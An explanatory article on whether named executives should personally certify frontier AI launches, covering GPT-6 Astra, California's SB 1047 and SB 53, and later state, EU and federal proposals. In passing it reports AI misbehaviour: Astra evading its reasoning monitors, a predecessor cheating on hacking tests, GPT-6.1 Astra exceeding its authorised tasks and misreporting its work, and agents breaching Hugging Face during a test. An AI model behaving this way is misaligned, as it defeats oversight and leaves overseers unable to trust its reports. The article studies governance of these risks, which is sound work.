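# Personal certification of AI launch safety by named executives

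## What does it mean for an executive to certify a launch?

In personal certification, a named individual signs a statement that something is true and faces legal or professional consequences if it is false. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives of companies listed in the United States certify their companies' financial reports. In the European Union, a named professional certifies each batch of medicine before it goes on sale. Since 2024, legislators have considered similar requirements for the officers who release powerful AI models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a senior officer to sign a developer's statement of compliance, and later laws and bills include parts of the idea.

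OpenAI published much of what it knew about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September 2026, which makes the launch a useful example. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reported that the model could find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Other results were reassuring. In tests that tried to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated hacking exercises with a planted opportunity to cheat, Sol cheated in 56% of tests and Astra never did. From these results OpenAI concluded, "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but no individual put their name to that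 statement.

Astra is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. Laws often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The exercises above are evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI ran them under a safety framework, a developer's written rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do before it trains or releases a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then.

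Test results alone do not justify a launch. An argument has to connect them to the intended use, and a safety case sets out that argument in order, with its evidence, to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list the usual forms: the model cannot do the dangerous thing, controls would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's own findings had ruled out the first argument. The other two had support, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported a weakness in the controls. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers instructed it to. Someone had to weigh that weakness against the good results when deciding whether to launch.

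### Deciding, certifying and answering for it

Certifying a launch means making a statement that can be false, whereas approving one is a decision, which can be wise or foolish. Liability is a consequence that the law attaches to a person or a company. People tend to confuse the three, and a law meant to change behaviour has to specify which one it targets.

OpenAI's own arrangements supply a decision without a certificate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then accepts any remaining risk and makes the go/no-go decision, and the board may reverse it. The leadership can also decide without the group. Nothing in this procedure requires the decider to sign a statement to anyone outside. (The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting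 the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

Conversely, a head of testing could certify that her team had completed its protocol but have no say in whether the product ships, much as an outside auditor signs an opinion on accounts that a company's directors have approved.

Executives can be liable without signing a certification. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence and halt some other AI development. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers who recklessly violated it could face up to 20 years in prison. The offence would be the violation itself, whether or not they had signed anything. Liability can also fall on a party other than the one that decides to launch. OpenAI's *Frontier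 Governance Framework* of May 2026 makes an Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For the decision to deploy, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which leaves that decision to the chief executive.

A signer may also escape liability after a disaster, because the certificate makes her liable only for false statements. If an officer truthfully certifies that her company ran certain tests and the model then causes terrible harm, the certificate gives nobody a claim against her, though another law might.

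### The parts of a certificate

Any certificate has to settle six things, and OpenAI's statement of 1 September shows how much a public announcement can leave open.

| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's statement on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Which individual answers | None; the subject is "we" |
| Claim | What would have to be untrue | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
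| Evidence | What the signer relied on | Benchmarks, expert-led attacks, attempts to break the safeguards |
| Date | The moment at which the claim must hold | Two days before release |
| Addressee | Who may rely on it | The public |
| Consequence | What follows if it is wrong | None set out for any individual |

The date of a certificate matters more for a model than for most products, because a developer may go on training the model after release, connect it to new tools or learn of a new way round its safeguards. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company keeps a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and checks at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. A certificate could similarly expire or oblige the signer to correct it.

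A statement's weight depends partly on who receives it. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency on a material matter is a crime, even without an oath. The rules for remarks to journalists are looser. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, described Astra's hacking abilities to reporters. Her remarks had a named speaker, a claim and a date, but they were only a briefing because no certification rule applied to them.

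### Three kinds of claim

Most of the difficulty lies in what the executive claims. An outcome claim is a statement about the product, such as "Astra will not enable a cyberattack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage". (OpenAI defines severe harm as damage on that scale, or the death or grave injury of thousands of people.) The public would most like to hear this kind of claim, but nobody can check it on launch day. One remedy is to state a probability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 10% limit on the chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Giving a probability is more candid about uncertainty, but the claim is harder to prove false, because neither a single attack nor a year without one would show whether the figure was right.

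A process claim describes what people did, such as "we ran every test in our protocol on the version of Astra that we released". An inspector with access to the logs could check it within days. But it can be true of a dangerous model, because the protocol may be poor or the tests may miss something. OpenAI itself treats any one round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may turn out to do. The 91.5% refusal rate is also a process claim. It records how the model responded to a particular set of requests from testers, so a reader who treats it as a forecast of what criminals will manage is mistaking a process claim for an outcome claim.

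A belief claim is a statement about what the signer knows or thinks, such as "I know of no unreasonable risk from releasing Astra". That statement is false only if the signer did know of such a risk. OpenAI's sentence about its safeguards is also a belief claim, but its subject is "we", the company. The chief executive, the advisory group and an engineer who had watched Astra evade a monitor might hold three different opinions, and it is hard to say whose opinion would make the sentence false. If one named person signs the statement, an investigator at least knows whose emails and briefings to read.

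### What the law must prove about the signer's mind

Suppose a chief executive signs the process claim, but a team has skipped one of the tests. Whether she is liable depends on the mental state that the law requires. Under strict liability, she is liable because she signed a false statement, regardless of what she knew. Under a negligence standard, she is liable if a reasonable person in her place would have found out. Under a recklessness standard, she is liable if she was aware of a serious risk that the statement was untrue, perhaps because someone had warned her that testing was behind schedule, and signed anyway. Under a knowledge standard, the most demanding of the four, she is liable only if she knew about the missing test.

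Each higher standard of fault is harder to prove and spares more people who merely made a mistake. Legislatures often combine standards, for example by punishing carelessness with a fine and lying with prison. The Sanders-Casar bill uses recklessness. A proposal that senators were debating in the same month is closer to negligence, though it is aimed at companies. Under it, the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

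Perjury is the crime of lying under oath, and US federal law extends it to written declarations signed "under penalty of perjury". Prosecutors must show that the statement was false, that it was material (it could have influenced the matter at hand) and that the signer did not believe it. The maximum sentence is five years. An honest error is not perjury, however careless. The Supreme Court held in Bronston v. United States (1973) that a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. In that case, a film producer who was asked about his own Swiss bank accounts had answered by talking about his company's.

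More people fear a perjury charge than could be guilty of the offence. An executive who sincerely believed her model was harmless would not commit perjury by saying so, even if it went on to kill thousands. Perjury best fits a claim about what she believes, because a memo in her inbox could show that she knew of a risk she denied knowing about. For claims about process, the Bronston rule encourages narrow wording, because a literally true statement is not perjury even if it misleads. A company could truthfully say "we ran every test in our protocol" even if it had dropped the most worrying test from the protocol the week before.

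### Why ask for a signature, and why not

The arguments for and against personal certification are mostly predictions about how people behave, and some can be tested against long experience with signatures in finance and medicine.

Supporters of personal certification point to the limits of company fines. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, allows penalties of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and because the company pays it, the person who chose the launch date may not be affected.

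An officer who answers personally for a statement also has a reason to ask which tests failed, who objected and what nobody had time to check. In a large developer, the answers may be scattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes how, in July 2026, the company divided that work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, so no single team held the whole picture. A signer would need someone to combine their findings.

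Outsiders would also know whom to question. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision to slow Astra down. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and often found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a post in detail. Campos and colleagues want each risk to have a "risk owner", one person responsible for managing it, but that role is internal. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) stresses how little outsiders can do to verify what developers report about their own safety. A certificate would add a name to those reports, but outsiders still couldn't see the files behind them.

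However, the person who signs may be the wrong one. A company that picks its own signer has a strong incentive to choose its head of safety, whose advice the chief executive can overrule. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. If the group's chair had to sign, the law would punish someone who could not have stopped the launch, and the person who could have stopped it would be better protected than before.

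The signature may also come to mean very little, because lawyers will draft the text and will prefer wording that cannot be proved wrong. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their safety frameworks relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An officer who certifies that the remaining risk is "acceptable" under such a framework has signed a statement that hardly any evidence could contradict.

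Personal certification could also make executives too cautious. A signer would be liable for the harm a released model does, but not for the good a withheld one might have done. OpenAI expects Astra to help defenders find and repair security flaws, and concedes that its safeguards will sometimes interrupt that work. A signer who feared liability would tighten them further. Restraint may not require personal liability, either. Later in September OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that it strayed beyond its authorised tasks and did not always report accurately what it had done. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The company made that choice under a governance framework that assigns legal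 responsibility to corporate entities. But one such decision, made in a month of intense public scrutiny, is weak evidence of what firms do without that scrutiny.

The last objection is that certification may deter the people best qualified to sign. They know most about what the tests miss, so they have the most reason to refuse. Someone who had read closely how Astra evaded its monitors would hesitate longer over "I know of no unreasonable risk" than a colleague who had skimmed the summary. If the careful candidate turns down the post and the other accepts it, the person with less reliable judgement will sign the certificate.

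## What did California's SB 1047 ask a technology chief to sign?

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. Both the March and final versions required a company's chief technology officer, or a more senior officer, to sign a yearly statement that the company was complying with the bill. Between those versions, legislators changed the standard the company had to meet, the agency that would receive the statement and the consequences of lying in it.

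The bill applied to "covered models". In the spring these were models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or expected to perform as well as models of that size. In June legislators dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million. They wanted to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and damage of at least $500 million from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a human did them.

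### A claim about a model that did not exist yet

The first certificate in the spring versions came before training. The 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the developer of a covered model to decide by then whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, leaving a safety margin and allowing for changes people might make to the model after training. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause one of the listed disasters, where doing so would be much harder without such a model.

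Because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, the bill allowed a comparison. The developer could make the determination if the new model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks, and be no more capable overall, than either a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or another covered model with its own determination. The developer then certified the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

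A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. After training, it tested the model and could make the determination then if the results were good enough.

On 16 April legislators made the step before training optional and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". Under the California Legislature's text of that date, a developer that claimed the exemption in good faith but turned out to be wrong still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other conditions. But it could not rely on an exemption if it had ignored a danger that a rival with a comparable model, or the National Institute of Standards and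 Technology, had already identified.

The bill did not say which individual had to sign for an exemption. The technology chief had to sign only for models without an exemption, whose danger the developer could not rule out. The strongest claim in the bill, that a model had no catastrophic capability, therefore came from "the developer", usually a company, while the technology chief certified only that the company had met its duties.

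The exemption did not last. In June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed removing it. The committee also proposed that, from 2028, developers need a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Someone outside the company could then have blocked a release by withholding the certificate. According to a digest on the legislative tracker Plural, a later version required a yearly audit instead.

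### Could a developer go to jail?

In the 8 April text, the penalty of perjury applied to the certificate for the positive safety determination but not to the officer's annual certification. Legislators extended it to the annual certification eight days later, and that change was still in the bill in June.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) recounts that the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail merely for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software. The most extreme critics claimed that the state's new Frontier Model Division, which would have received the certificates, could imprison people for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". He added that developers would not commit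 perjury just because their model caused harm or they wrongly predicted its performance.

Wiener was right about the law. California's offence, like the federal one, requires a knowing lie, and Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely bring such charges and even more rarely win them. Much of the certification depended on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", which would have made a conviction even harder. The threat of prosecution was more serious for statements of plain fact, such as whether the company had built a way to shut the model down or had run the tests in its protocol.

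Some critics made a better argument, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause. Even an innocent officer would find an investigation expensive and frightening. Wiener's reply addressed who could be convicted but not who could be investigated.

### The August amendments

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August, two weeks before the final votes, and several changed what the officer's signature would mean. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

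The amendments changed the certification to a "statement of compliance", which would go to the state's Attorney General because they also abolished the Frontier Model Division. They removed the perjury clause too, and Calvin wrote that the bill now imposed no new criminal liability, leaving false statements to existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings describes that law as the state's standard civil liability for lying to the government and suggests that the change might matter little, since perjury convictions are rare. That may underrate the clause, because an officer signing under penalty of perjury has a reason to ask for the files first, even if convictions are rare.

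The final bill did not replace the clause with any penalty aimed at the signing officer, and it specified no mental state, such as intent or recklessness, for the officer. It was stricter with outside auditors, who could owe civil penalties, capped at $10 million for related violations, if they broke the audit rules intentionally or with reckless disregard.

The standard of safety also changed. Under the California Legislature's text of 5 June, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but the June text stated that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Researchers at the California Institute of Technology still objected that the bill demanded a virtually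 impossible level of confidence. Brookings considers that a misreading and thinks it probably contributed to the standard's removal.

Its replacement, "reasonable care", is the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Calvin justified the switch by arguing that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. The switch moved the test from how confident the company could be in the result to how the company behaved. A developer might do everything a sensible developer would do and still have little idea whether its model could help to build a weapon. It would have had trouble justifying its protocol under the June wording, but its officer could probably sign under the August wording. Brookings expected less rigour in safety but more certainty about the law, since courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

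Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for the most significant change in a letter of July 2024. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for harm but have much less power to punish poor safety practices before any harm occurred. The amended bill allowed civil penalties against a developer only when a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The passed text also listed injunctions and did not tie them to harm. It was therefore slightly wider than Brookings described in concluding that the Attorney General could now sue only once harm had happened or was imminent.

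The bill provided no civil penalty if a company filed a careless signed statement about a model that never hurt anyone.

Many opponents still objected to the bill. In a letter of 23 August, published by the trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition acknowledged the change on perjury but said the bill still imposed untenable liability risks on developers.

| Version | Officer's yearly document | Recipient | Perjury clause on it | Standard of safety |
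|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Certification | Frontier Model Division | No | Reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability |
| 16 April | Certification | Frontier Model Division | Yes | The same |
| 5 June | Certification | Frontier Model Division | Yes | Reasonable assurance |
| As passed | Statement of compliance | Attorney General | No | Reasonable care |

### The final statement, item by item

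Section 22603(f) of the bill that the California Legislature passed required the developer to submit the statement every year for as long as the model, or any version of it that the developer controlled, remained in commercial or public use. The signer had to be the chief technology officer or "a more senior corporate officer", so a company could not give the job to a head of safety who ranked below the technology chief. It could still choose a technology chief who had no final say over the launch. At OpenAI, where the chief executive or a designate makes that decision, the technology chief's signature would have satisfied the bill.

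The officer would have signed a statement of compliance "with the requirements of this section". Most of those requirements were steps to take, but the section also forbade a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Certifying compliance with the whole section therefore implied a judgement that the model posed no such risk at launch. No wording in the bill limited the statement to what the officer knew.

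The statement first had to include an assessment of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or help to cause, including their nature and magnitude. It also had to give the result of the developer's required pre-release assessment of whether the model was reasonably capable of causing such harm. An officer could not simply write that the model was safe. If testers had found that it could help with a cyberattack on a power grid, the statement had to include that finding.

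The next item was an assessment of the risk that following the protocol might not be enough. It was in the bill from the spring onwards and is the bill's most unusual part, because it required a company to declare its compliance and then estimate how far compliance might fail to protect anyone. The two statements are consistent, since some risk may remain without being unreasonable. But a frank estimate would also be the first document a lawyer asked for after a disaster. A court could consider how rigorously the developer had investigated and documented its risks when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, which gave some reward for candour. Even so, a company's lawyers would probably have preferred a short, general answer.

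The last item required the statement to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials he or she had reviewed and the testing or other evaluation that supported the statement. It also had to give contact details for any third parties on whom the company had relied to validate its compliance. In June, the corresponding item had only let the Frontier Model Division ask for other useful information. The later version added the officer's duty to explain but removed the threat of perjury.

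This item would probably have been the most useful to an investigator. A technology chief who had read only a two-page summary would have had to say so or lie about something easy to check. The bill also required the developer to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it let the Attorney General see the full protocol and the yearly audit report on request. An investigator could have compared those documents with the officer's account.

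The public would have seen less. The developer had to publish redacted copies of its protocol and audit report, but not the officer's statement.

### A statement due after the launch

The California Legislature's final text gave a developer up to 30 days after first making a model available for commercial or public use to submit the signed statement, so nobody would have had to sign before release. If the bill had become law and covered GPT-6 Astra, the statement could have arrived as late as 3 October, a month after the launch.

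The deadline also ran from the first time the developer used the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. On one reading, a company whose engineers had been using the model for ordinary work since July would have owed the statement in August, before a September launch. Owing it before launch would have been an accident of timing, which a company could have avoided by keeping the model in testing until launch day.

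Before release, the company had to assess the model, record its tests, take reasonable care over safeguards and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable. An officer who knew they would have to sign within a month of release might have insisted on seeing the evidence earlier. But if the officer refused to sign, the model would already be in use, and the refusal would have put the company in breach without requiring it to withdraw the model. This matched what supporters said they wanted. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had emphasised that the bill did not create a state licensing regime for AI.

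A developer that had filed a statement for a model did not need to file another when it released a modified copy, if the copy still counted as a derivative of the original. A change that made the model more dangerous could therefore go without a signed assessment until the next annual statement.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed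 them. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

None of these reasons was about the officer's signature, so the veto is poor evidence that personal certification was unacceptable. But the first reason does expose a gap in the signing requirement. Whether anyone had to sign depended mainly on how much computing power a company had bought, so the technology chief of a firm with a cheap model trained specifically on the biology of viruses would not have had to sign anything.

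After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to draw up a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

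## Who answers by name for a frontier model release in 2026?

After the veto of SB 1047, each developer continued to write its own rules about who may release a frontier model. Legislators have since passed laws that hold companies to those rules, and six technology executives have signed a promise at the White House. Almost none of these measures require the officer who approves a launch to sign a claim about the model.

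### Who decides inside the companies

Anthropic's rules came closest to identifying who made release decisions. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. Anthropic has publicly named the officer, so an outsider could identify both people. The company has since rewritten the policy around regular reports on risk.

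At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designate decides whether to release a model, on the advice of an internal group. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 leaves the decision to the appropriate corporate governance body, which must find the safety case acceptable before a model with dangerous capabilities goes on general release. Meta's framework of February 2025 gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, demand stronger safeguards or approve the release. xAI's risk document of August 2025 provides for individual owners of particular risks, but the owner of cyberattack risk, for example, does not necessarily decide whether to launch.

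None of these documents requires an individual to certify a launch to anyone outside the company. The public usually gets a system card, a long report of test results that the company publishes under its own name. The card can show how a model scored on a virology test, but it seldom identifies who read the score and decided to release the model. A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, so outsiders can't rely much on even a clear internal rule about who decides unless a law backs it.

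### What the state laws ask for

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, gives the frameworks that backing. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Developers must also follow these frameworks. Each framework must describe how the company reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the internal governance that enforces its rules. A company could meet both requirements without naming anyone.

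SB 53 does not require any officer to sign anything. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and forbids the larger developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt, so a company that made a careless false claim would break the law even if it believed the claim. That is close to a negligence standard and much easier to breach than the perjury clause that legislators removed from SB 1047. But any fine falls on the company, whoever wrote or approved the statement.

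SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. An officer who had received such a warning could not easily claim later that she knew nothing about it. The reports would therefore provide some of the evidence needed for a case against an individual, but SB 53 creates no offence for individuals.

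The law's purpose helps explain the choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies the power to check their claims. A legislature that mainly wants information has reason not to frighten the people who supply it.

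New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but did not require them to sign anything. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. According to Broadband Breakfast, the signed act requires safety disclosures and incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

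Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their own safeguards, beginning in 2028. Unlike SB 53, it puts an outsider's judgement on record. Broadband Breakfast's account of the three state laws covers frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits, but mentions no officer's certificate in any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, which may be one reason companies have found them tolerable.

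### Named roles in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act makes the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally a company, responsible for meeting its requirements. Providers face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the Commission received in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

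That chapter divides responsibility by role. A committee of the board might oversee the most serious risks. The executives who run research or products would be responsible for those risks, someone such as a chief risk officer would monitor them without also running those businesses, and auditors would check the whole arrangement. This is more specific than anything in the American state laws. Having one executive sign for a release could blur the separation between running the business and monitoring its risks. Nobody in these roles has to certify the report that the company sends to the Commission's AI Office when it puts a model on the market.

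China's rules do require a named individual. Since 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion have had to file details of those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, and in 2023 the government extended this duty to generative AI services. The filing names a person responsible for algorithm security. China's Cybersecurity Law also lets regulators fine the managers directly responsible for a violation, as well as the company. However, the person named in the filing does not have to certify that a particular model has passed its tests or is safe to release.

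### The FRONTIER Act: outsiders sign

The main federal bill would introduce signatures from the people who check the developers, rather than from the developers themselves. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

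The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose more duties on bigger developers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. The lead auditor would sign the report to certify its results. The report would also have to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. An auditor could therefore report that the head of safety had the title but no authority, although the bill does not specify what would happen next.

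Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier's lead partner would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material, that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations.

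The partner would then have to sign a harder statement, an opinion on whether the developer's planned fixes for any problems were adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The developer would have 14 days to describe the fixes, and the partner would have another seven to sign the opinion. The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The opinion is a claim about what the partner believes, but it comes close to a judgement about the outcome, and the bill requires nothing similar from any officer of the developer. The developer's follow-up report to the government would have to include the name, email address and telephone number of the verifier's partner, but would not have to name any officer of the developer.

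The partner would take less personal risk than this suggests. The bill makes a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured person or a victim's representative proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. It forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but the penalties in that part apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier would mainly risk losing its licence, although the general federal law against lying to an agency would presumably still apply to whoever signed.

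A developer would have to publish a report on each new model before or at release, with its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. This timing is better than SB 1047's, under which the statement could have come a month later. The bill forbids the developer from knowingly stating anything inaccurate or conveying a false impression in that report. The ban on false impressions would cover literally true but misleading answers, which are not perjury under the Bronston case. But because the bill requires knowledge, it would not punish a careless falsehood, which SB 53 might. The company would pay the penalty, up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

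The bill would also make developers file a yearly disclosure statement naming three points of contact, one of them responsible for answering inquiries under the act. The contacts could be junior employees, and the public list of developers would leave out their details.

### When an executive could go to prison

The FRONTIER Act's one serious threat to individuals is criminal punishment for violating an order to suspend or restrict a model. The commerce secretary could give a developer such an order after finding that its model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the secretary made a new finding. Anyone who wilfully violated an order, or wilfully directed or induced someone else to do so, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

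If the secretary suspended a model and the chief executive told engineers to keep it running for one large customer, the chief executive could go to prison, even though she had signed nothing. Her earlier decision to launch the model, even against the advice of her whole safety team, would carry no new criminal risk under this clause, because the offence is defying the government after it has acted.

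The version introduced in July would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas, including what developers disclose to a state about how they manage catastrophic risk. An officer's statement of compliance addressed to a state attorney general, as in SB 1047, would probably count as such a disclosure. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is meant to displace.

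That clause has divided the sponsors. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Her outline would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

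### Other proposals in Congress

Several other proposals would give the government more say over release. Most rely on shutdown powers, reviews or permits, so they have little need for an officer's certificate. The table shows their status at the end of November 2026.

| Proposal | Control over models | Reported consequence | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the Homeland Security Department can order it after an incident | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
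| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency reviews models before release | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations | Referred to two House committees in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI, then federal approval before deployment | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals, forced dissolution for companies | Introduced in September |
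| National AI Charter Act | Companies need a federal charter, renewable every ten years | Inspectors could order emergency shutdowns | Framework only |

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that would give a government agency 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If a disaster followed a review, a company that had followed every recommendation could say that the government had found nothing else to fix. Reviewers might well know more than the company about weapons or cyberattacks, but they would also take on some of the blame.

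The Kill Switch bill leaves a gap in responsibility before launch, because it covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but that breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. Most proposals, including SB 1047, attach their main duties to release, so few would expect any officer to have signed before OpenAI's incident did its damage.

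The "reasonable steps" proposal that senators were debating in September would also put its duty on companies. Anthropic's transparency proposal of July 2025 came closer to a certificate. Each large developer would have published a statement certifying that it was following its safety framework, and a false statement about compliance would have been illegal. But the company would have certified this, with no individual named.

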